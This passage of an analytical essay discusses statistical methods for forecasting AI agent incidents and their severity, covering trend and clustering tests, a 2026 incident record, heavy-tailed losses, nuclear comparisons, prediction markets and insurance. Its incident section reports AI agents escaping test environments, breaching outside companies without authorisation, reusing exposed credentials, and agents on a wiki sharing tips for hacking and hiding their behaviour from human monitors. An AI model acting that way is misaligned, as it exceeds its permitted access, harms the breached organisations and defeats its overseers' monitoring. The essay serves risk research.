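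Another test is to fit a Weibull distribution to the gaps between incidents. A shape parameter below 1 suggests clustering, and one above 1 suggests regular spacing. A rising incident rate lowers the estimate because it mixes long early gaps with short later ones. Pooling developers with different incident rates also lowers it, and so do duplicate entries, which create tiny gaps. Merging nearby incidents removes short gaps and raises the estimate. The forecaster also has to include the unfinished gap since the last incident as "at least this long", or she will underestimate how long gaps can be.

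With n gaps, the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated shape is about 0.78/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shape k at the 5% level, she needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.78 / ln k)²

| True shape | Gaps needed | Years at four incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 38 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 430 | 107 |

The eight invented incidents have seven gaps between them, so an estimated shape of 1 would have a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.78. That range includes k = 0.6, which gives a falling hazard. The formula also understates the error for short records. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate is too high on average, by about 16% with ten gaps and about 50% with five, so a few random incidents tend to look more regular than they are.

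### Comparing and checking whole models

A forecaster can compare complete models by how probable they make the observed dates. For a process with rate λ(t), the log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

The sum is larger if the model's predicted rate was high when incidents happened. The integral is the total number of incidents the model predicted, so a model cannot get a high score just by predicting a high rate all the time.

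Extra parameters make it easier to fit accidents of the data. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) therefore adds a penalty for each of the p parameters:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

The model with the lowest AIC is preferred. A constant rate has one parameter, a Weibull renewal process two and a simple Hawkes process three, so the Hawkes process has to make the record more than 7 times as probable as the constant rate does. A common correction for small samples adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the AIC of a model with p parameters fitted to n incidents. With eight incidents, the correction raises the required ratio to about 100. It comes from ordinary regression, so it is only a rough guide here.

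The AIC ranks only the models the forecaster has thought of. If the true rate was growing, a Hawkes process with a constant background rate can score better than the constant-rate model because its triggering term fits the growth. The forecaster should allow the background rate to change before she concludes that incidents trigger one another.

Even the best of the models may fit poorly, so the forecaster can check it with time rescaling. This means measuring each gap between incidents by the number of incidents expected during it under the model. If the model is correct, the rescaled gaps follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, because the chance of no incident in a period with M expected incidents is exp(−M).

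In the earlier Hawkes example, incidents occur on days 0, 10 and 24. Under that model, the two gaps become 0.31 and 0.55. Under a constant rate of four a year, they become 0.11 and 0.15, and only about one gap in seven should be 0.15 or shorter. Two short gaps prove little, but a long series of them would count against the constant rate.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of the rescaled gaps with the exponential distribution. With eight gaps, the test rejects the model at the 5% level only if the observed and expected cumulative shares differ by more than 45 percentage points at some gap length. The test is even less likely to reject the model if the forecaster fitted it to the same gaps. She should also check whether short rescaled gaps tend to follow one another, because the overall distribution can look exponential even when they do.

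### Different fixed rates or true contagion

In 1943 the mathematician William Feller showed that we cannot always tell from accident counts alone, however many there are, whether one accident makes another more likely. Statisticians had found that these counts often follow a negative binomial distribution. One explanation was that people have different but fixed accident rates. Another was that everyone starts with the same rate and each accident raises it. Feller pointed out that both can produce exactly the same distribution.

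The same problem arises with AI developers. Suppose each developer in one industry has a fixed incident rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one incident a year. In another industry, every developer starts at 0.69 incidents a year, and each incident permanently adds 0.69 to that developer's rate. In both industries, half the developers have no incidents in the first year, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on.

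A developer with one incident in the first year has a 56% chance of at least one more in the second year if rates are fixed, and a 75% chance if incidents are contagious. Preventing the first incident would not change the developer's later incident rate if rates are fixed, but would halve it if incidents are contagious.

Incident dates help a little in testing which model fits. With contagion, 59% of first-year incidents fall in the second half of the year, compared with 50% under fixed rates. The Laplace test would need about 200 incidents to detect this difference, and growth in AI use could produce the same pattern.

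Some kinds of contagion cannot be distinguished from an unknown fixed rate, even with perfect dates. Suppose each developer's rate after n incidents in t years is (1 + n)/(1 + t), so each incident causes the rate to rise and quiet time lowers it. The same formula also gives a forecaster's average estimate for a developer whose rate is fixed but unknown. Any given sequence of dates has the same probability under both processes.

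A forecaster can recognise fading contagion more easily if she can follow the same developers for years. Under fixed rates, a developer with many incidents this quarter should still have more than average three years later, while the effect of fading contagion will have disappeared. She can also compare developers with similar models, use and safeguards to reduce the fixed differences between them. To identify contagion that doesn't fade, she needs evidence of how one incident led to another, or a case where someone prevented an incident for reasons unrelated to the developer's underlying risk.

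### The 2026 incidents by two sets of dates

The five merged agent incidents above the unauthorised-access threshold are enough for a trend test and a rough test for clustering. There are too few of them, and their dates are too vague, for the other tests. Even if the four gaps between incidents were known exactly, the estimate of the Weibull shape parameter would be uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

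The calculation below dates the occurrence of Anthropic's breaches to mid-April, the health websites (as one event) and the internal-systems case to mid-June, the wallet payment to 26 June and the Hugging Face attack to 11 July. By disclosure date, Hugging Face comes first, on 16 July, followed by Anthropic on 30 July. The Australian health website is third because The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) covered it in September, before the OECD's November entry. The internal-systems and wallet cases are both dated 16 October.

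The table gives the Laplace statistic U for records that end on 31 October 2026.

| Start of the record | U by occurrence | U by disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | −1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 July 2025 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The incidents seem to be increasing when dated by disclosure, and the increase is statistically significant for the two earlier starting dates. When the same five incidents are dated by occurrence, the results range from a slight fall to a slight rise, and none is significant. The exact days in April and June are unknown, but this makes little difference because the first figure only varies between −1.6 and −1.0.

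An earlier start raises U by adding empty months at the beginning, but some of these may be empty only because nobody was looking for incidents. The end date has a similar problem, because many incidents from September and October will not be known yet. If the record ends on 30 September, the three occurrence figures become −0.9, 0.7 and 2.0, and the last just reaches significance.

The result of the clustering test depends on how incidents are merged as well as how they are dated. The next table gives the variance-to-mean ratio of the seven monthly counts from April to October. The total of eleven breaches counts each victim separately, with all three of Anthropic's breaches in April.

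| Dates used | Five merged incidents | Eleven breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure | 1.3 | 5.5 |

Five random dates would give a ratio of at least 1.7 about 16% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the merged incidents are clustered by date of occurrence. Eleven independent incidents would give a ratio of at least 2.7 only about 1% of the time. However, five of the breaches belong to one weekend's campaign and so were not independent, and the low probability mainly confirms that related breaches should be merged.

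A single wrong date can also change the result. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page dates all three Anthropic breaches 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed them. If the forecaster uses that date for the merged Anthropic incident and keeps the occurrence dates for the other incidents, the ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.2. Chance would produce a ratio that high only 4% of the time, so she would report significant clustering.

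Duplicate entries are even more misleading. At least five entries in the OECD's monitor concern the Hugging Face attack: *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated 26 July; *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), 28 July; *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), 31 July; *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), 23 August; and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), 6 September. Some also cover other cases. A forecaster who mistook them for five attacks would see three in six days and two more over the next five weeks, much like an earthquake and its aftershocks.

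Even the companies involved did not realise at first that they were dealing with a single incident. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began investigating a breach of its own systems on 19 July. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that the breach and the attack on Hugging Face were the same incident.

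U also depends on which cases are included. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that from 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board. Anyone may edit the wiki, so it is debatable whether this meets the unauthorised-access threshold. The AI Incident Database dates the whole episode to 24 May, and the public learned of it in September. For the record from April, including the episode with 11 May as its date of occurrence would change U to −1.6 by date of occurrence and 2.0 by date of disclosure.

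Other cases could change the results again. The AIID also lists a case in which Google's Gemini reportedly got into three companies' protected systems during a security test. On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that agents from several AI companies had reached the live systems of Indian organisations. News reports of its advisory do not give the dates of the access. *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed four Australian government websites, which could count as one incident or four.

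Companies searched their logs because of the July attack, so the record over-represents the months they searched. People became interested in clustering because that summer's incidents seemed close together in time, so testing for clustering on those same incidents makes the p-values too small. A fair test would use only incidents that occur after the forecaster has written down her hypothesis. For now, the dates are no reason to favour a growing or self-exciting model over a constant rate, or to rule out either of those models.

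### How incidents are connected

When the dates of incidents fit more than one explanation, evidence about what happened can distinguish between those explanations. DseWiki shows one way incidents could spread between agents, with one agent's success helping later ones. Fortune (2026) reports that agents shared tips on DseWiki for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page. To show that one serious incident triggered another, an investigator would still have to trace a later breach to one of these tips.

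The Indian cases look more like the result of a common cause. *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* (Aryan) reports that, according to CERT-In, agents "re-derived" and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. If each agent found the credential for itself, both operations depended on the same unrepaired weakness, and the first did not cause the second. But if one agent saved the credential and others used it, the first operation helped cause the second. CERT-In also described criminal campaigns in which attackers returned, on a larger scale, to victims who had not fully fixed the problem. That is closer to true contagion, because the attackers may have learned from the first attack that the victim was worth attacking again.

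Anthropic's three breaches probably also share a cause. They involved three different models, but according to the AIID all three happened during tests run with Irregular, which was also involved in one of the OpenAI escapes. In each breach, a model looking for a fictional target reached a real company. IST suggests more broadly that leading developers may have crossed the same capability threshold at about the same time. Incidents would then become more frequent at several companies at once, even if no incident influenced another.

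Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say that to establish causes, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Investigators could use logs to check whether an agent had read about an earlier attack before repeating it, and system documentation to check whether two agents had the same faulty set-up. Public databases usually lack this information because much of it is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep it and give it to investigators on request.

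Data on agent-hours would help separate growth in use from growth in danger. The forecaster could plot cumulative incidents against cumulative agent-hours instead of dates. If only use had grown, the line would be roughly straight and the gaps between incidents, measured in agent-hours, would be exponentially distributed. Clustering that remained on this scale would be better evidence of triggering than clustering by date. Monthly totals would be enough, so companies would not have to reveal what their agents were doing.

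### What mandatory reports have added so far

Mandatory reports could eventually provide a more complete record than news stories or voluntary disclosures. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state does not appear to have published any count of these reports, but the law requires an annual anonymised summary from 2027.

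The count may be very small even then, because the law's threshold for reporting is high, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like the summer's attacks. The recommendations, released on 18 November, propose broader reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A lower threshold would help forecasters, but they would have to treat the date of the change as a break in reporting, or they would mistake the additional reports for an increase in danger.

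The EU has published little more. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI after the DseWiki case, but would not say when it received it, according to ABC Color. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another case, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

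Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers tests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act applies once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. A lawyer called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as in service. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Until this is settled, forecasters can infer little from an empty official record about how many tests have gone wrong.

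Reporting duties cannot reveal incidents that nobody has detected. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, none of the victims in the Indian cases had noticed the access, and the developers found every case in internal reviews. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have revealed the June wallet payment before September. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

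Aviation shows that a better reporting system can capture most incidents of some kinds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to US regulators. At least ten other sources supplement the main reporting system, and their reports sometimes overlap.

The overlap between two lists of incidents gives an estimate of the total, including incidents on neither list. If developers report 20 incidents and outside researchers find 10, of which six are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 10 / 6, or about 33. The calculation assumes that the two groups find incidents independently, but famous incidents are likely to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Victims' reports would be a poor second source if victims notice nothing, as in India.

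Wei and Heim also warn that the prospect of fines can discourage people from reporting voluntarily. Incidents might then appear to become less frequent after enforcement begins, even if their true frequency hasn't changed.

### Pauses as experiments

In principle, forecasters can use pauses in AI training and testing to check whether past incidents change the hazard. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot.

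A fall in incidents during a pause would be weak evidence because fewer agents are running. It would be more useful to compare incidents per agent-hour before the pause and after work resumes. A lasting fall in that rate would suggest that repairs caused it, while a temporary fall would suggest that people were more vigilant for a while.

The pauses were also too short to provide much evidence. At four incidents a year, a two-week period has an 86% chance of containing none. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a pause halved the rate per hour, a forecaster would need about 68 incidents in total. If use stayed constant and the rate fell from four incidents a year to two, collecting that many would take more than eleven years on each side of the pause.

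The companies also paused after an unusually bad period, not at random, so a return to the average rate would look like an effect of the pause. They searched their logs more carefully at the same time, which could hide a real fall in incidents. Developers that did not pause could serve as a comparison, but only if they looked for and disclosed incidents in the same way.

### Scoring forecasts made in advance

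A forecaster can avoid much of this after-the-fact judgement by recording each model's forecasts before the outcomes are known and scoring them afterwards. The Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if an incident occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 63% scores 0.14 if there is an incident and 0.40 if there is none.

Suppose one model assigns a 63% chance of an incident to each quarter and another assigns 42%, and five of the next eight quarters contain an incident. The first model has the better average Brier score, 0.23 against 0.28, where lower is better. The logarithmic score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities each model assigned to the actual outcomes, also favours the first model. The difference in total logarithmic scores corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about two, so a forecaster who had given both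 models equal weight would now give the first about two-thirds.

Telling the models apart with confidence takes longer. If the true chance is 63%, it takes about 34 quarters on average for the evidence to favour that figure over 42% by 20 to 1. Forecasts for the first week after an incident can be more informative. A single incident in that week would reduce the weight of the Weibull model with k = 2 relative to the constant-rate model by a factor of about 14.

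A forecaster can learn faster by forecasting for several developers and severity thresholds, and by scoring her whole predicted distribution of incident counts instead of only yes-or-no forecasts. But she should not treat overlapping forecasts as independent, because one incident can settle several of them.

Each forecast needs a saved copy of the record it used and a fixed set of model parameters. Otherwise a modeller can adjust the model after seeing the results, as the hackathon team did with its prediction intervals. Modellers should also compare every model with a simple baseline, such as the constant rate estimated from the same saved record.

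Scoring a quarter as soon as it ends favours models with low forecasts, because some incidents are disclosed late. A late disclosure can change the outcome from "no" to "yes", but the reverse happens only if an incident turns out to be misdated or below the threshold. The forecaster can publish provisional scores when the quarter ends and make them final on the settlement date stated in each forecast.

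## Estimating incidents more severe than those on record

If no recorded incident has been as bad as the one a forecaster is worried about, she has nothing to count, and her answer depends heavily on the prior. She can get further by starting from milder incidents, which are common enough to have a measurable rate, and multiplying:

rate of severe incidents = rate of all incidents × share above the severity threshold

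*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses this step for firms that rely on the same software service. If their AI agents cause incidents at a constant rate of λ a year, and each incident has a probability s of disrupting the service and costing all the firms income, the chance of at least one such disruption in a year is 1 − exp(−sλ). With four incidents a year and an illustrative s of 5%, that chance is 18%.

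The share of incidents above a given severity is usually harder to estimate than the overall incident rate. Suppose one of the eight incidents in the invented two-year record caused more than $100 million in damage. The observed share is 12.5%, but its 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 53%. At four incidents a year, that interval corresponds to a range from one such incident in 80 years to two a year.

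Severity data on AI incidents is poor. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from MIT's tracker, each with 30 severity ratings, and treats the ratings as ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 2 by an unknown amount, so we can't use the ratings to estimate how quickly incidents become rarer as damage grows. Abraham and colleagues classify 96% of incidents in the vehicle series as negligible or minor. They found a rising trend when they weighted incidents by severity (p = 0.078), but the three most severe incidents have a weight of ten each and could easily influence it.

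### Whether minor and severe incidents share causes

Estimating the number of severe incidents as a fixed share of all incidents makes sense if severe incidents have the same causes as ordinary ones and differ only by chance, such as when the same fault happens to affect a more important victim. Halving the number of minor incidents would then also halve the number of severe ones.

For decades, safety managers used the number of minor accidents to estimate the risk of severe ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many accident researchers now reject a fixed ratio, because minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. For example, the number of falls and cuts at a refinery is a poor guide to whether a tank will explode. Before an explosion killed 15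 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken declining injury rates as a sign that its American refineries were safe.

This objection rules out forecasting a destructive attack by AI agents from a count of chatbots' false answers. A count of agents' break-ins that did little damage is a better basis, because a destructive attack could begin in the same way.

Even then, the share may change. Trout and colleagues find that the largest losses per incident appear to be rising because people are using AI for more consequential work, while incidents per unit of use fall. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for sudden changes. In its mathematical model, small fluctuations near a critical threshold can cause large jumps in a system's behaviour and a distribution of damage with many extreme values. There is little data on AI risk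 to test this, according to the paper.

### Power-law tails

Many kinds of damage have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. The standard model is a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. Above some minimum u, the chance that an incident costs more than x is

P(cost > x) = (x/u)^(−α)

where a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Suppose four incidents a year cost at least $1 million. The table shows how often one would cost at least $100 million.

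| Exponent α | How much rarer than at $1 million | Rate per year | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.55 | 13 times | 0.32 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 6 times | 0.63 | 47% |

If costs beyond the first million instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of $10 million, incidents costing at least $100 million would be about 20,000 times rarer than those costing at least $1 million.

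When α is 1 or less, the power law has no finite mean. Real damage has some upper limit, so the true average is finite, but it depends on where that limit lies. The observed average is misleading because it tends to jump whenever a new worst case occurs.

A short record gives only an imprecise estimate of α. The standard error is about α/√n, where n is the number of incidents, so an estimate of 0.7 from eight incidents has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.2. Incidents 100 times as costly could then be anywhere from 3 to more than 200 times rarer.

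Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, show how a power law can arise from escalation. An accident does some initial damage and then, with probability β, gets past the next safety barrier, where the damage grows by a factor Λ. It can escalate again in the same way. If Λ is the same at every step, the chance of at least n escalations is β^n, while the damage grows roughly as Λ^n. The exponent is therefore

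α = −ln β / ln Λ

If one accident in five escalates at each step and the damage grows tenfold each time, α is 0.7. If better containment reduced that share to one in ten, α would rise to 1, and accidents that do 100 times the initial damage would become a quarter as frequent. Preventing half of the initial accidents would only halve the frequency of these larger ones. For AI agents, the barriers to escalation might be the walls of a test environment, an outside organisation's defences and limits on what a stolen password gives access to.

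A power law that fits small losses may not fit large ones. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) assumes that small and catastrophic cyber losses follow the same power law. It finds the law plausible for small losses and uses it to estimate how likely losses of $100 billion or more are. The paper acknowledges that far too few catastrophes are on record to test the law on them directly.

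### Different rates from similar nuclear records

Nuclear power has a much longer record than AI agents, but researchers still disagree about how often severe accidents happen. Engineers estimate the risk by modelling chains of failures inside a plant. According to Sornette and colleagues, these models typically predict one case of core damage per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. Three to five cases have occurred in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending partly on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one case or three. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, using lists from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

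Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured severity in dollars instead, which let them use 174 accidents. They estimated that accidents costing at least $20 million occur 0.002 to 0.003 times per reactor-year, or about once a year worldwide, and that their costs since 1980 follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.55. Assuming the higher accident rate and an even heavier tail for the largest losses, they estimated that an accident as costly as Fukushima would happen once in 75 years on average. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2023), they used a larger set of 216 events and estimated that it would take 60 to 150 years for the chance of such an accident to reach 50%.

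The next table converts these estimates to a common period, assuming a constant rate and 388 reactors, the number Wheatley and colleagues used.

| Estimate | Event | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' models | Core damage | 4–32% |
| Cases counted by Sornette and colleagues | Core damage | 54–86% |
| Rose and Sweeting | Core melt | 65% |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 174 events | Loss as large as Fukushima's | 12% |
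| Wheatley and colleagues, 216 events | Loss as large as Fukushima's | 5–11% |

The threshold explains some of these differences, since most core damage costs far less than Fukushima did. The engineers' models probably also give low figures because they leave out some of the ways disasters can happen. Sornette and colleagues say the models treat each reactor separately and neglect cascades and interactions with the surroundings, both of which mattered at Fukushima. They estimate that the models understate the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about a hundred. The gap for core damage is much smaller and is estimated from only a few cases.

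The estimate also depends on the tail chosen for the loss distribution. With the same accident rate but an exponent of 0.55 throughout, a loss like Fukushima's would occur about once in 125 years instead of once in 75. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that the yearly loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded ranged from $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the accident rate and the tail.

The researchers also disagree about whether the industry learned from its accidents. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning effect, depending on which list of accidents they used. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of accidents of all sizes fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl in 1986, while the distribution of costs did not change significantly. With more data, Wheatley and colleagues found that the distribution had changed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The median cost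 fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became heavier. They suggest that safer plants and fuller reporting of small accidents both contributed. A forecaster who saw fewer and smaller accidents and assumed that disasters had become rarer to the same degree would have been too optimistic.

The largest accidents may follow a different distribution from the rest. Sornette calls such events dragon-kings. The four largest radiation releases are close together in size and well above what a power law fitted to the others predicts. Wheatley and colleagues found this difference statistically significant (p = 0.04), but they had only 15 releases, and the evidence from costs was weaker, with p-values around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) notes that Fukushima accounts for 60% of the cost of all 184 events in its data, which would imply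 an exponent of 0.4 under a pure power law. It concludes that the largest accidents are dragon-kings. If the same is true of AI, a model that fits the small incidents perfectly could still underestimate the size of the worst ones.

### Forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold

Members of Metaculus, a site that combines its members' probability estimates, have directly forecast whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. In October 2025 their combined estimate was 80%, from 141 forecasters, according to the sidebar of another question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…*, by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023). An earlier copy of the forecast's own page, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, shows 75%, from 135 forecasters.

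A forecaster can turn such a probability p into a constant hazard over the remaining T years:

hazard = −ln(1 − p) / T

With p = 0.8 and 6.2 years left, the hazard is 0.26 a year, or a 6% chance in any three months. If a year passed without such an event and the hazard estimate stayed the same, the forecast for the rest of the period would fall to 74%. That year would be only weak evidence against the estimate, because a hazard of 0.26 implies a 77% chance of no event in any one year.

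A companion question sets the threshold at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The forecast stood at 40% in October 2025, which gives a hazard of 0.08 a year, about a third of that for the lower threshold. This implies a power-law exponent of 0.5 for deaths, where the threshold is ten times higher, and only 0.2 for damage, where it is 200 times higher. The exponent for deaths is probably more meaningful, since 1,000 deaths seem easier to reach than $200 billion in damage. But only 41 people had answered the question, and an earlier copy on Metaculus shows 25% from 36 people. Combined with 75% for the lower threshold, that 25% implies exponents of 0.7 for deaths and 0.3 for damage.

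The wording excludes much of what people fear. The AI has to behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that criminals deliberately used AI to cause would not count. Disasters caused by human negligence, such as poor monitoring, don't count either, which could exclude an escape from a badly isolated test environment, as in several of the 2026 cases. But an outage that physically harmed nobody would count if it cost $1 billion. Software failures can cost more than that. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost businesses several billion dollars in 2024.

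The question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* on the prediction market Manifold (not the company Manifold Security) uses almost the same threshold but excludes ordinary software bugs and counts AI-led cyberattacks. In July 2025, traders gave a 15% chance of such an incident by the end of 2025 and a 71% chance by the end of 2030. The average hazard between those dates is ln(0.85/0.29)/5, or 0.22 a year. That is close to Metaculus' figure, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because the two sites define the event differently and their users read much the same news.

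Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which has a threshold of $100 million, stood at 25% in May 2026 for the rest of the year, equivalent to roughly 0.45 incidents a year. It had only 26 traders. Its AI-written criteria include economic harm from market disruptions, so the traders may have had a fall in share prices in mind.

Another Manifold market has a threshold of 1,000 deaths and includes deaths from self-driving cars that add up over several years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The hazard formula is misleading for this kind of question because the total could cross 1,000 through many small accidents, and the chance of crossing it in a given year would depend on how many deaths had already occurred.

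### One model and many losses

Many organisations use the same few AI models, so one fault can harm hundreds of them at once. Under the counting rule for merged incidents, this is a single incident with many victims. Incidents may still occur independently of one another, but some are very large. A forecaster who counts each victim as a separate, independent event will underestimate the harm in the worst years.

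Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model and together suffer an average of four losses a year, each costing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is 0.8%. Now suppose that only two losses a year are independent, and the rest come from a shared fault that appears on average once in 50 years and hits 100 firms. The average is still four losses a year, but the chance of at least 100 in a year is now about 2%. A response team prepared for nine losses a year could handle 99% of years in the first case, but the shared fault would overwhelm it in about 2% of years in the second.

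Insurers normally deal with uncertain losses by covering many customers, but that doesn't help against a common fault. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for this. If a common failure occurs with probability q in a year, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss with the failure − average loss without it)²

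as the number of customers grows. In the example, the average loss per firm is $2,000 in a normal year and $102,000 in a year with the common fault. The standard deviation therefore stays at about $14,000 per firm however many firms the insurer covers, as long as the fault hits a tenth of them. With independent losses at the original rate, it would be $2,000 for 1,000 firms and $200 for 100,000.

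*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies six conditions for insurability to AI, including that losses be independent of each other. The researchers compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider dependence on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on, the clearest new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many customers. The comparison is based mainly on what insurers say publicly about their cover, so it contains no evidence of how often such failures happen.

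Insurance claims would be the natural source for that evidence, since they record what each incident cost, but Xu and colleagues write that histories of settled claims for AI agents do not exist yet. They instead tested their pricing method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 records of real coding agents, using fixed rules to convert the agents' actions into losses. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sample results unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but does not establish whether real customers will suffer those losses. Trout and colleagues write that if the tail is heavy enough, covering more customers can increase an insurer's exposure to catastrophe faster than its income from premiums. This problem is separate from common faults, and AI insurers may have both.

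### Scenarios and expert judgement

Extrapolation is most useful when the severe incident is perhaps ten times worse than the recorded ones and could happen in the same way. Changing the tail exponent from 1 to 0.4 makes the forecast rate four times higher for an incident with ten times the damage, but 250 times higher for one with 10,000 times the damage. The forecast for the larger incident therefore depends almost entirely on what is assumed about the tail.

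An attack on the US power grid that causes $100 billion in damage is an example of the second kind. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing that much damage would require a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people. This is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. GovAI therefore worked through two ways an attacker might cause such a blackout, by physically damaging critical equipment or by starting a cascading blackout and keeping it going. It found no single narrow technical obstacle and concluded that the main constraint appeared to be the attackers' operational capacity. A forecaster can use this finding, which a count of past grid attacks would not have provided, to decide what to watch, such as whether AI agents are taking over work that used to require a large,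 skilled team.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general method of this kind. Assessors trace how a system's capabilities could lead to harm, write down their assumptions, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities. The method is adapted from the one engineers use for nuclear plants, so it may also miss routes to disaster. Wisakanto and colleagues think the problem is harder for AI, because assessors cannot break a model down into parts with known failure rates, and the system itself may create ways to fail that nobody has considered.

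Scenarios also need a probability for each step, and most steps have no data. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests borrowing a distribution from a similar technology and adding a small probability ε of an extreme failure, with a heavy-tailed distribution for its severity. For a warehouse robot that uses AI, most of the distribution could come from data on older robots. Experts would choose ε and the shape of the tail, and revise both as incidents accumulate. This is a sensible way to organise a forecast, but the estimates for severe incidents mostly reflect the experts' assumptions. With four incidents a year, raising ε from 0.1% to 1% raises the rate of extreme failures from one in 250 years to one in 25.

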